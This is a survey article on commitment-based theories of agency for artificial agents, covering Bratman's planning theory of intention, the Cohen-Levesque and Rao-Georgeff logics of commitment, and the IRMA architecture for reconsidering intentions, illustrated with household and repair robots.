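# Commitment-based models of agency: formalising commitments, reasons and revision for artificial agents

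## What it means for an agent to be committed

Commitment-based models of agency are theories of decision-making that describe an agent partly by what it has decided to do and what would make it change its mind. A commitment is a goal, plan or claim that an agent treats as settled until some condition for dropping it is met. The idea owes most to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who developed it at Stanford University in the 1980s. Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up almost at once because they were trying to build machines that had to act before they could finish reasoning. The models developed alongside an older account of rational choice that uses only beliefs and desires.

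### Beliefs, desires and expected utility

In the standard picture an agent has beliefs, which decision theorists represent as probabilities, and desires, which they represent as numbers called utilities. To evaluate an action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

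A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a household robot has to buy ingredients for a dinner worth 10. If it goes to the shop at 2pm, it has a 95% chance of getting them, so the trip has an expected utility of 9.5. If it goes at 4pm, delays on the road cut the chance to 80%, but the robot gains a free early afternoon worth 1, for a total of 9, so it should go at 2pm.

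Few theorists think that agents do, or should, perform this calculation in their heads. The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that on the standard interpretation decision theory is not a procedure for deliberation (weighing options to settle what to do). Its usual justifications derive probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts.

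The usual tool for modelling sequential choices is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. A solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state so as to maximise expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A more realistic variant, in which the agent sees only imperfect signs of the state, is by Cariani's account the gold standard for analysing sequential decisions. Neither version represents the agent's past decisions separately, so the designer has to include an earlier decision in the state if it is to matter later.

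### What an intention adds

Philosophers of action also began without such a place. Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons and Causes" treated talk of intention as a way of describing actions. To say that someone raises an arm with the intention of hailing a cab was only to connect the movement with a desire for a cab and a belief about how to get one. But a person can intend to write a book review without having opened the book, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), and then there is no action yet to describe. Davidson came to accept this in 1978, and most of the field followed. (A minority, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, still denies that intending is a state of mind. On their view someone who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already, however faintly, on the way to visiting it.)

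Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, started from these intentions about the future and argued that they are a third kind of state, alongside belief and desire. An intention is a commitment to one's own future action, or to bringing about a result. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons for agents to form such commitments instead of making every decision when it is time to act. Deliberation takes time, which is often short at the moment of action, so it helps to make some decisions beforehand. Agents also need to coordinate with other people and with themselves at other times, which is hard to do while they are still undecided.

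His example is a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Once he intends to take it, he no longer has to decide when to leave, but he does have to decide how to get from the hotel to the airport, so only ways of getting there are worth considering. The afternoon limousine would do, but he already plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without weighing it. That leaves a cab and a bus, and he compares their speed and convenience with their cost in the ordinary way. He still weighs options using his beliefs and desires, but his earlier intentions limit which options he weighs. When it is time to leave, he will normally go without reconsidering.

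The example rests on two demands on an agent's intentions. The first, which Bratman calls strong consistency, is that the agent could carry out all its intentions together if its beliefs were true. The second, means-end coherence, requires the agent to work out, by the time it needs to know, how it will do what it intends.

An agent can rationally desire things it knows it cannot have together, but it cannot rationally intend them all. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives the example of wanting to play basketball today and also wanting to finish a paper today, while knowing there is time for only one. The essay also describes an ambidextrous player who tries to hit a target in each of two video games at once, knowing that the games are linked so that hitting both is impossible. Trying for both is sensible because it raises the chance of hitting one, but the player cannot rationally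 intend to hit the first target and also intend to hit the second. An agent can therefore try skilfully and earnestly to achieve a result without having settled on it.

A commitment can settle a choice between equally attractive options. Expected utility does not rank one above the other, but an agent can pick one and plan around it from then on. For example, a robot that has chosen the northern of two equally good shops can tell someone to meet it there.

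Other people also plan around an agent's intentions. If Bratman knows that you seldom reconsider a lunch appointment, he will be more willing to make one with you and to go out of his way to keep it. People rely on their own persistence in the same way. An author can justify early sacrifices for a book only by trusting that they won't use every snag as an excuse to give it up. It is unclear how much of ordinary life works this way. In a review of Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram says that mobile phones have got people used to rearranging things almost minute by minute, and that these arrangements are scarcely plans in Bratman's sense.

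### Partial plans and limited computation

A policy for an MDP specifies an action for every state. A plan, in Bratman's sense, is a set of intentions linked as means to ends, and it usually has large gaps. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), which brought the theory into artificial intelligence, describes two kinds of gap. Some are stretches of time, as when an agent has plans for a lecture, a meeting and the school run but nothing yet for the hour between the last two. Others concern means, as when someone decides to buy a book on the way back from the lecture but leaves open which route to take and which credit card to use.

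The second sort of gap affects which plans conflict. Spending all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for the book, but not with a plan to buy the book, since a card would do. An agent that fills in details too early therefore creates conflicts it could have avoided. It also wastes effort, because the world will change in ways it cannot foresee, often leaving detailed plans for the far future of little use.

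If so much is uncertain, why settle anything in advance? Bratman and his co-authors answer with the cost of computing. An agent without limits might work out, at every instant, which available action maximises expected utility. A real agent takes time over the sum, and the longer it takes, the likelier it is that the world has meanwhile moved on and falsified the assumptions that went into it. Earlier commitments make the sum smaller. Take a robot with seven one-hour slots between noon and 7pm and ten things it could do in each. That makes ten million possible afternoons. Fix two of the slots and a hundred thousand remain. (Practical planning programs do not list schedules one by one, but they too generally have less to search when part of the answer is fixed.)

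This argument fails when deliberation takes little computation. Cariani cites Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, who tested such agents in simulation and conceded that if deliberation is extremely simple, a separate process for screening options may be redundant. Cariani replies that many ordinary problems, such as choosing when to change the subject of a conversation, are too open-ended for brute computation. That seems right, though it makes the case for commitment depend on the task and the hardware. The argument from coordination is stronger here, because the person waiting outside the northern shop needs the robot to have settled on that shop, however fast the robot can think.

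### A robot with two appointments

van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, tell the story of a household robot, Bobby, that fails in three successive versions. The first drops its current task whenever somebody gives it a new one, and finishes nothing. The second puts everything off to keep its schedule free, meets an open bridge on the way to the grocery store, and arrives minutes after closing. The third has instructions to buy ingredients at 2pm and cook at 6pm. Around noon another member of the household tells it to clean the house thoroughly. The cleaning takes three hours, the robot misses its shopping trip, and at 6pm there is no dinner.

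According to van Zee and colleagues, the last version fails because it can schedule its commitments but cannot reschedule them. A better robot would hold "shop at 2pm" and "cook at 6pm" as intentions. When asked to clean, it would look for a time that fits around them, without reconsidering whether to cook dinner. Cleaning takes three hours, so starting at noon would overlap with the shopping trip. If shopping takes an hour, the robot can clean from 3pm to 6pm and still keep both intentions. A robot that weighed all its options afresh might reach the same timetable, but it would have to do so again after every interruption, so others could not rely on its plan to cook dinner.

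If the robot could not reconsider its decisions, it would still shop at 2pm and cook at 6pm after learning at 1pm that the dinner guests had cancelled and the household was going out. If a neighbour fell on the stairs at 1:55pm, it would step round him and leave for the shop on time. The decision was good when the robot made it that morning, but the robot would have no way to revise it in light of later news.

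### Reconsidering and revising

Cariani warns against confusing two questions about changing commitments. Reconsideration concerns when an agent should reopen a question that a commitment had settled. If the agent does change its mind, the question of revision is how the rest of its commitments should change so that they fit together again.

In Cariani's illustration, you have planned a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical, and have bought train tickets and booked a hotel, when one of your favourite artists announces a show near Washington on the same dates. You might or might not reconsider your plan. If you do, you may still choose the musical, and then nothing else needs to change. You have to undo the hotel and train bookings only if you choose the concert. The robot whose guests cancel is in a similar position. It has good reason to reconsider dinner, but the household may still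 want to eat at home. If it does drop the dinner, the shopping trip is no longer needed (unless the house is out of milk), and the cleaning no longer has to wait until three.

Davidson and Bratman differ on how reluctant an agent should be to reconsider an intention. Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, a judgement based on present information that no longer binds the agent if that information turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks the comparison is misleading because reconsidering takes time and effort, and the agent has usually built other plans around the intention. An agent can therefore reasonably act on an intention even if it would, just as reasonably, have abandoned it after reconsidering. This is the core of the idea that intending involves commitment, and it is surprising from the standpoint of expected utility. Whether this makes the intention itself a reason to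 act is disputed.

Research has tended to treat reconsideration and revision separately. The planning architecture of 1988 addresses reconsideration, with a test for letting a conflicting option back into deliberation. The logic of van Zee and colleagues addresses revision, specifying what else an agent must give up after accepting a new fact or a new intention. Other logics of intention, in the line of Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, specify when an agent may drop a goal. The division is useful, but the two questions overlap. Bratman holds that anyone who comes to believe an intended action impossible must reconsider at once, so the incoherence that revision deals with can itself require reconsideration.

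### Commitments to act, to others and to claims

The robot's shopping trip is a commitment to act. If the robot has also promised the household dinner at seven, it has a commitment to other agents. The two differ in who can cancel them. An agent may drop a private intention when its own reasons change, but a promise binds it until the other party releases it or something excuses it. Until then, the other party can hold the agent to the promise. Reliance alone does not create this kind of obligation. For example, a shopkeeper who sets his clock by a customer's daily walk has no grounds for complaint if she stays at home one day.

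The robot also treats it as settled that the shop stays open until five. This is a commitment to a claim, and it should depend on evidence because the robot can't keep the shop open by deciding to, the way it can make itself go shopping. Commitments to claims and commitments to actions still depend on each other. Bratman and his co-authors note that someone who plans to attend a meeting can assume in further planning that she will be there. In van Zee and colleagues' running example, a robot that intends to buy food comes to believe that it will be able to cook afterwards, and it must drop that belief when it gives up the intention.

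### The objection that intentions are nothing new

All of this treats intention as a state distinct from belief and desire. Cariani cites J. David Velleman and Michael Ridge for the objection that an intention, even if it is not identical to any single desire, may still consist of a suitable combination of beliefs and desires. "Intention" would then be a convenient label for that combination.

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, works out a version in detail. Someone intends a result, on this account, if three things hold:

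1. They desire the result.
2. They believe that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the result more likely.
3. If they came to believe that the situation had arrived, the desire and the belief would set them to behaving that way without further practical reasoning.

On this account, for a cook to intend to have dinner, it is enough that she wants dinner, expects 2pm to come, thinks that a trip to the shop then would help, and would set off on seeing the clock. The account can also answer a common complaint against reductions, that a person may want something above all else and still be deliberating about it. Such a person fails the third condition, because she would not act "without further practical reasoning". But the account relies heavily on that phrase, which comes close to meaning that the matter is settled, and this is the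 feature Bratman thought beliefs and desires leave out.

Sinhababu explains the search for means by the power of desire to direct attention. Someone locked out of the house, for example, immediately starts thinking of ways in. He regards this as a contingent fact about human desire. Bratman makes a stronger claim, that an agent who never works out how to do what it intends is making a mistake, regardless of where its attention goes. He did not claim to have refuted the reduction outright. In 1984 he called his argument against it indirect, since it rested on the plausibility of a theory that treats intentions as distinct.

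Cariani argues that, for artificial agents, it matters little whether intentions are made of beliefs and desires. A designer can store intentions separately and use them to screen options and direct the search for means, and they will then play a different role from mere desires either way. Sinhababu would not object, since he offers his account as a description of human psychology and concedes that people could build artificial intelligences whose intentions are not composed of beliefs and desires. Cariani's argument does not settle the dispute about humans, and it shows only that a designer can give an agent a separate store of intentions. Whether the store is worth having depends on how well the agent performs with it, which depends largely on how the agent decides when to reconsider.

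## Rules for keeping and dropping a goal

A robot that stores its intentions needs a rule for when to drop them. With too loose a rule, it would abandon its shopping whenever someone asked it to clean, and with too strict a rule, it would buy food for a dinner that had been cancelled. Around 1990, two pairs of computer scientists wrote such rules in formal logic so that they could prove how an agent following them would behave. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, defined commitment in terms of belief, goals and time. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated intention as a basic notion alongside belief and goals ("BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention) and wrote separate axioms for how long an intention lasts.

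### Possible worlds and time

Logicians usually represent an agent's beliefs by the set of possible worlds it has not ruled out. A possible world is one complete way things might be, past, present and future. The agent believes a statement if it is true in every world the agent has not ruled out. At noon, for example, the household robot believes that the kitchen is empty, because the kitchen is empty in all of these worlds. It believes neither that it will rain nor that it will stay dry, because it rains in some of these worlds and stays dry in others.

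Cohen and Levesque treat each world as a single sequence of events. An agent chooses which worlds to aim for, and its goals are whatever is true in all of them. BEL(p) means that the agent believes p, and GOAL(p) means that it has p as a goal. The agent can choose only worlds it thinks possible, so it cannot have a goal that it believes will never come about. A drawback is that everything the agent believes also counts as a goal, because it is true in all the chosen worlds. A robot that expects the sun to set tonight therefore has the sunset as a goal. "Goal" is a technical term here, and Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) replace it with "choose" in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*.

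The definitions also need a few expressions for time:

- ◇p: p is true now or will be at some later time.
- □p: p is true from now on, so that □¬p means p will never be true.
- LATER(p): p is false now and will become true.
- BEFORE(p, q): if q ever becomes true, p becomes true first.

### The persistent goal

Let p be the statement that the ingredients are in the kitchen. If the robot believes that p is false and has it as a goal that p become true later, it has what Cohen and Levesque call an achievement goal. The belief is there so that an agent does not pursue something it thinks it already has. But an achievement goal could disappear a minute later for no reason at all, and so they add a condition on how it ends. In the version that Creel and colleagues set out, the result is the persistent goal:

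P-GOAL(p) = GOAL(LATER(p)) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER(p)))

The last part means that the agent will not give up the goal before it comes to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true.

An agent must drop a goal p once it believes that p is already true or can never become true. Suppose the robot finds the shopping already on the counter. Then p is true in every world it thinks possible, so it can no longer choose worlds in which p is false now and true later. If it learns instead that it can never get the ingredients, p comes true in none of the worlds open to it. The persistence condition adds that the agent will not drop the goal for any other reason.

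That is a severe rule, and its inventors call an agent that follows it fanatically committed. When the guests cancel at 1pm, the ingredients are neither in the kitchen nor out of reach, so the fanatical robot goes shopping. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly revised definition with room for a reason, q:

PGOAL(p, q) = BEL(¬p) ∧ GOAL(◇p) ∧ UNTIL(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p) ∨ BEL(¬q), GOAL(◇p))

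Here UNTIL(r, s) means that s stays true until r becomes true. The reason for a goal is usually another goal. The robot has the goal of getting the ingredients relative to its goal of making dinner. The theory assumes that agents know their own goals, so if the robot gives up making dinner, it will know this and can give up the shopping too. The goal of making dinner can in turn depend on the belief that guests are coming.

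Losing the reason for a goal is a weaker ground for dropping it than finding the goal impossible. Once the robot believes that q is false, the persistence condition no longer requires it to keep the goal of shopping, but it may still choose worlds in which it shops. It can give up the dinner and still buy the food without violating the definition.

### From a goal to an intention

A persistent goal can be satisfied by someone else. If a neighbour leaves the right groceries on the doorstep, the robot has what it wanted. To intend an action, an agent has to be committed to doing it, and to doing it knowingly. Cohen and Levesque therefore define intending an action *a* as a persistent goal of having done *a* immediately after believing that one was about to do it:

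INTEND₁(a) = P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS(a))?; a))

The question mark turns a statement into a test that succeeds if the statement is true at that moment, and the semicolon means "followed by". Levesque and colleagues also require the agent to believe throughout that it is doing the action.

Intending a result takes a longer formula, because the agent may not yet know how it will bring the result about:

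INTEND₂(p) = P-GOAL(∃e DONE([BEL(∃e′ HAPPENS(e′; p?)) ∧ ¬GOAL(¬HAPPENS(e; p?))]?; e; p?))

The agent is committed to having done something, *e*, that made p true. Just beforehand, it must have believed that some course of action would make p true, and it must not have been aiming only at worlds in which *e* does not make p true. The second requirement excludes flukes. Suppose the robot runs into a trolley while crossing the car park, and exactly the right groceries fall into its basket. It believed it would get the groceries somehow, but in all the worlds it was aiming for it got them at the till, so the collision does not fulfil its intention.

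On its own, this rule would make the robot go into the shop and buy everything again. Levesque and colleagues avoid that by making one goal depend on another. The robot intends to shop relative to its goal of having the groceries, so it can drop the intention to shop once it finds that it has them.

### Three strategies for keeping an intention

In Rao and Georgeff's model, each possible world is a tree with one past and many possible futures. The branches are things the agent could do, and an agent that is unsure of the facts considers several trees possible. An ordinary decision tree would show the separate worlds as outcomes of chance and the branches as the agent's choices. Rao and Georgeff call something optional if it is true on at least one path into the future and inevitable if it is true on all of them. It may be optional that John will eventually visit London, but it is inevitable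 that the world will eventually end.

Goals and intentions have their own trees. The agent cuts branches from a world it believes possible to get one it wants, then cuts more to get one it is committed to. So whatever the agent intends to be able to achieve, it must also have as a goal and believe to be possible.

None of this determines how long an intention lasts. For that Rao and Georgeff offer a choice of three axioms. If INT stands for INTEND(inevitable ◇p), the intention that p come about whichever path events take, and U for "until", the axioms are:

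- Blind commitment: INT → inevitable(INT U BEL(p))
- Single-minded commitment: INT → inevitable(INT U (BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p)))
- Open-minded commitment: INT → inevitable(INT U (BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p)))

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent drops it if it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the result as a goal. Suppose the robot intends to have the ingredients in the kitchen by six, and only one shop is within reach.

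| Strategy | The shop closes for the day at 1pm | The guests cancel at 1pm and the shop stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind | Sets off for the shop anyway | Goes shopping |
| Single-minded | Drops the intention on learning of the closure | Goes shopping |
| Open-minded | Drops the intention, since it cannot have a goal it believes impossible | Drops the intention if it no longer has the ingredients as a goal |

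An agent must believe that what it intends is possible, so the blind robot can keep its intention only if it fails to believe that the closure has ruled out the purchase. Rao and Georgeff also adopt an axiom that no intention lasts forever, and they use it to prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. A robot outside a locked shop would be wrong to believe this. The single-minded robot has a milder version of the problem, because it must keep the goal of getting the ingredients for as long as it thinks it can get them, whatever happens to the dinner.

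An agent can also mix strategies, and Rao and Georgeff find one mixture particularly interesting, in which the agent is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. This mixture seems a poor design for the robot, which could abandon the dinner at 1pm and still go out to buy the food. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should never be more committed to its means than to its ends. The relativised goal of Levesque and colleagues comes closer to meeting this requirement, because it makes the shopping depend on the dinner.

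### Intending the filling without the pain

Someone who goes to the dentist for a filling may be certain it will hurt without intending the pain. If it didn't hurt, she would hardly think her plan had failed. A logic has the side-effect problem if it implies that she intends everything she expects to follow from what she intends.

The problem is hard to avoid when goals are defined using possible worlds. In every world that the patient thinks possible, the filling comes with pain. She chooses worlds from this set in which her tooth gets filled, so she is in pain in all of them, and pain is one of her goals by Cohen and Levesque's definition. They reply that it need not be a *persistent* goal. If she later hears of a better anaesthetic and stops believing that fillings hurt, she can drop the pain from her goals without first believing that she has suffered it or never will. Rao and Georgeff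 object that this reply depends on her belief changing, so the problem remains for a patient who will always believe that fillings hurt.

In their own logic, every world that the agent believes possible must have a pruned counterpart among its goal worlds, but the goal worlds can include others as well. If the filling is painless in even one of the patient's goal worlds, pain is not a goal, however firmly she expects it, because it is not true in all of them. She can still use the belief in planning, for example by taking a strong painkiller with her. This result is right, but the reason for it is odd, since she aims at a world she is certain she does not live in. It is hard to say what in the patient's mind this extra world represents.

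The device also does not help with consequences that follow by logic alone. Rao and Georgeff's agents intend every logical truth and every logical consequence of what they intend. Rao and Georgeff point out that most possible-worlds logics have a similar defect, known as logical omniscience.

### Intentions that are true in the same worlds

If two statements are true in exactly the same worlds, an ordinary possible-worlds model treats them as one, and an agent that intends the first intends the second. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that this is a mistake even when the agent knows that the statements go together. (Logicians call a distinction hyperintensional if it separates statements that are true in all the same worlds.)

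In one of their examples, a citizen of a monarchy intends to pay her taxes to stay out of trouble with the law. She knows that the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, and therefore that "her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies" are true in the same worlds, at least among worlds where the monarchy's customs hold. She may still intend only that her taxes are paid. In another example, a ticket clerk has 48 tickets, one for each hourly train from each of two platforms, and a customer asks for service (2;13). The clerk knows that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00, but intends only to hand over the ticket with the right number, because the time and platform don't matter for the task.

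Ignorance cannot explain these cases. Khaitovich and Özgün explain the tax case by appealing to control, since the citizen controls whether she pays but not what the monarch does with the money.

To represent this they tie an agent's intentions to the decision it faces. The philosophers Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein had already done so, representing a decision as a way of dividing the possible worlds into options. But two simple statements that are true in the same worlds divide them in the same way, so the citizen would still intend the ceremonies. Khaitovich and Özgün instead treat each decision problem as a basic object with no internal structure. They add a function *s* that assigns to every statement the problems it would at least partly solve. An agent intends p if two conditions hold:

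1. p is true in all the worlds in which the agent's intentions are satisfied.
2. The problem that the agent is facing belongs to *s*(p).

For the citizen, the problem is how to stay within the law. Paying taxes helps to solve it and the ceremonies do not, so she intends to pay but does not intend the ceremonies, even though each statement is true wherever the other is. The logic keeps the principles that most theorists want: an agent that intends p does not also intend not-p, and an agent that intends p and intends q intends both together. An agent also intends whatever necessarily follows from something it intends, provided that the consequence bears on its decision problem.

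For this precision, Khaitovich and Özgün's function needs the modeller to specify, for each basic statement, whether it settles a decision, and the verdicts are only as good as that information. With Beddor and Goldstein's divisions, the modeller could work this out from the worlds themselves.

The dentist example is a problem for this logic too. It treats a statement and its negation as always bearing on the same problems, because deciding whether to bring something about is the same decision as deciding whether to prevent it. If a patient hesitates over a filling because she wants to avoid pain, then avoiding pain is part of her decision problem, and so is pain. If fillings necessarily hurt, the limited rule about consequences then implies that she intends the pain. This is the wrong answer, though the logic avoids it for a patient who ignored the pain while choosing. A formal account of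 control might help, but Khaitovich and Özgün leave that to future work.

Their logic also has no belief operator, no intentions about intentions and no account of change over time. It describes what an agent intends at a given moment, so it cannot express the persistent goal.

### Results without effort

The side-effect problem concerns what an agent intends, but the computer scientist Munindar Singh criticised Cohen and Levesque's theory mainly over what happens to an intention once the agent has it. According to Creel and colleagues, his 1992 paper identified three faults in the theory.

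A theorem meant to connect persistent goals with results states that if an agent has a persistent goal p, then p will come true, given three assumptions. No agent keeps a goal forever, this agent is never wrong when it believes p is true, and it does not come to believe p is impossible before it drops the goal. The agent must eventually drop the goal, and it can do so only after coming to believe that p is true or that p is impossible. The third assumption rules out the latter, so the agent believes p is true, and by the second assumption it is right. The proof does not depend on the agent's own actions, so it implies that a robot that met these conditions and had the goal of getting groceries delivered would succeed even if it did nothing.

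Rao and Georgeff noticed the same weakness in their own theorems, which hold even if the agent never acts on its intentions. They then proved a result for single-minded agents that perform only intended actions and keep their relevant beliefs after each action.

Creel and colleagues repair Cohen and Levesque's theory by assuming that agents do not procrastinate forever. A committed agent will at some point have a plan that it believes will achieve its goal, unless it comes to think the goal is impossible. The agent believes this only if the plan succeeds in every world the agent thinks possible. The robot that gives its 2pm trip a 95% chance of success does not believe that its plan will succeed, and on the repaired theory it intends the trip only in a weaker sense.

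Singh's other two complaints are about ordinary sequences of action. Under the original definition, an agent can intend an action only if it believes it has not just done it, so a robot that believes it has just rung a doorbell cannot intend to ring it again. Creel and colleagues answer that an agent intends an action to bring about some outcome, and that the outcome differs each time. A lumberjack wants each stroke of the axe to cut deeper, and someone who rings an alarm again wants to warn whoever is within earshot now.

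The remaining fault, which matters more for the household robot, is that an agent must believe, before it begins an intended sequence of actions, that the whole sequence is about to happen. If it intends two sequences, it must know in advance how it will fit their steps together. The robot that shops at two, cleans from three and cooks at six would need the whole timetable before leaving for the shop. In the repaired theory, an agent can have an intention in the weaker sense without a timetable, so the robot can fit in the cleaning as it goes.

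### Specifications and working programs

Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford, also objects that logics of this kind are hard to use, and would rather treat beliefs and intentions as entries in a pair of databases. His point is easy to see, since the formula for intending a result puts beliefs and goals inside an action, and that action inside a persistent goal. The agent it describes also believes every logical truth. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a thesis that preceded the joint paper, adds that no part of a real program's architecture corresponds to a set of possible worlds. This matters because researchers had practical uses in mind. Rao and Georgeff (1995) proposed agent-oriented systems for air traffic control, telecommunications networks and medical services, among other things, because conventional software for such work was difficult and expensive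 to build and verify.

Cohen and Levesque could reply that, as Creel notes, they offered their logic as a specification for designers to build to, and never meant a robot to reason in it. Creel thinks it succeeded as a specification, and he cites Nick Jennings's work on industrial robots and Milind Tambe's STEAM, a system for coordinating teams of agents. STEAM and Creel's own prototype both run on if-then rules. Working programs seem to have adopted the conditions for dropping a goal, which fit easily into such rules, more than the possible-worlds semantics.

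*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard vocabulary for recording the mental states of software agents. A program that uses it can look up when an intention began and ended and what justified it.

### Goals that are possible but too costly

An agent may have good reason to give up a goal that is still possible. In Singh's 1991 paper, Joe intends to go to Mars but changes his mind when he realises what the training would put him through. Under Cohen and Levesque's definitions he has to carry on, because he has not reached Mars and still could. Allowing him to drop the goal when his reason for it no longer holds does not help, because he still wants a place in the history books as a pioneer of interplanetary travel.

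A defender could answer that q can be any condition, including "the training is bearable", which would let Joe quit if the training became unbearable. But someone still has to choose q. A q that allows few reasons for quitting makes Joe nearly a fanatic, while "I still feel like going" lets him quit on a whim. The definition doesn't specify how to choose a condition between these extremes.

Singh considers loosening the rule so that an agent may drop an intention when it becomes too burdensome, not only when it becomes impossible. The rule then amounts to keeping an intention as long as its expected utility is positive. But an agent that calculates this at every moment doesn't need intentions, since it could do whatever is best each time.

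His own proposal lets commitment come in degrees. When an agent adopts an intention, it sets its level of commitment equal to the utility it expects. It does not reconsider until it has put in effort well above that level, or has tried every safe option it knows of that takes few resources. Someone committed to reaching the airport by six will try to hail more than one taxi, walk to a better corner, rent a car or ask a friend for a lift, but should not hijack a bus.

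This rule handles the case of Joe, whose training takes more effort than getting to Mars is worth to him. It handles the cancelled dinner less well. The cancellation adds no effort for the robot, so the robot stays within its effort limit and keeps shopping unless it deliberates again for some other reason.

Levesque and colleagues mention another remedy in a footnote. An agent could have a changing set of priorities and drop any goal that conflicted with a higher one. This would matter if a neighbour fell on the stairs at 1:55pm, as the robot was leaving for the shop. The robot has not bought the ingredients, it can still buy them, and the household still wants dinner, so a fanatical robot, a single-minded robot and a robot whose only reason for shopping is the dinner would all step round the neighbour. An open-minded robot would stop if it ceased to have the ingredients as a goal, but Rao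 and Georgeff provide no axiom about what would make it cease. Priorities would help, but somebody would have to rank helping a fallen neighbour above dinner, and decide whether helping a neighbour who has only dropped a bag also ranks above it.

The rules also don't specify what an agent should do after dropping an intention. When the shop closes early, the single-minded robot drops its intention to buy the ingredients but still intends to cook at six. It might order a delivery, cook something else from the cupboard or warn the household, and the axioms give it no basis for choosing among these. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their axioms cover only how an agent keeps its intentions, and they leave forming, modifying and reconsidering intentions to other work.

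All these agents can also tell instantly and without effort whether they still believe their goals are possible. A real robot would have to stop to check whether the shop was still open, which would delay its trip.

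## When to reopen a settled decision

A robot that never checks whether the shop is still open saves time, but it will sometimes walk there after it has closed. To address this, Bratman and colleagues (1988) gave the agent a quick test for deciding when an option that conflicts with its plans deserves serious thought. They did not specify what the test should be. Researchers have since proposed several versions and tried most of them on simulated agents.

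### The planning loop

The 1988 design became known as IRMA, short for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. An IRMA agent has four stores of information: its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of plans it knows how to carry out. Having a soup recipe in the library does not commit the agent to making soup.

The agent repeats four steps:

1. It collects options. One process looks for means to ends the agent already intends, and another proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings.
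2. A compatibility filter removes options that conflict with the agent's plans.
3. A filter override, running alongside the filter, checks the same options against a list of conditions. If a conflicting option meets one of them, it goes back in, and the intention it conflicts with is open for reconsideration.
4. Deliberation weighs the remaining options using the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent adds its choice to its plans.

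The household robot's filter would rule out cleaning at noon, which conflicts with the shopping trip, and allow cleaning from 3pm. Helping the neighbour who falls on the stairs also conflicts with the trip, but a sensible override would react to injuries and let that option through. The robot would then have to deliberate, and it could still decide to call an ambulance and go shopping.

The compatibility filter must also be quick. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it could check only for actions that overlap in time or space. For many such problems, a program can do this in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of actions. They also accept filters that make mistakes, including "leaky" filters that let some conflicting options through and "clogged" filters that block some compatible ones.

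An agent that comes to believe a plan is impossible must give it up, so it does not need the override. If the plan was a means to some end, the first step of the loop then looks for another means. This fills a gap left by the logical rules for dropping goals. For example, if the shop closes early, an IRMA robot looks for ingredients elsewhere because it still intends to cook. Bratman and colleagues leave designers to work out how the robot should monitor its plans for such problems.

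### Why the override makes mistakes

The override has to use much less computation than deliberation, since otherwise the agent might as well deliberate about everything. Cariani points out that the override must therefore be an imperfect predictor of what deliberation would decide. If it let through only the options that deliberation would choose, the agent could adopt them without deliberating.

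Bratman and colleagues illustrate the mistakes with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie's first job is to fix a terminal with a faulty display. Rosie assumes that the picture tube has burnt out, as tubes often do, and brings a new one. What Rosie should do on arrival depends on what it finds.

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | What it does | Was that the right call? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
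| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes | Turns the contrast up | Yes, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repairs it, which is slightly better | No, because the gain is smaller than the cost of deliberating |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Replaces it as planned | No, because the deliberation changed nothing |
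| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | Uses its own tube | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | No | Uses its own tube | No, because a little thought would have paid off |
| A slightly better spare, slow to compare | No | Uses its own tube | Yes, because comparing them would have held up important work |

In the last case, Rosie uses the worse tube and would have chosen the other one if it had deliberated. Bratman and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in the design, because deliberating and then switching would have been worse overall than carrying on. An ordinary comparison of the two tubes doesn't show this because it leaves out the effort of comparing them.

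Adjusting the override cannot remove all of Rosie's mistakes. If tubes are expensive, it makes sense for Rosie to reconsider whenever another way of fixing the display turns up, although this will sometimes waste time because the tube needs replacing anyway. If fewer things trigger the override, Rosie will waste less time but miss more savings. The best setting depends on how often each mistake happens and how much time or money it wastes.

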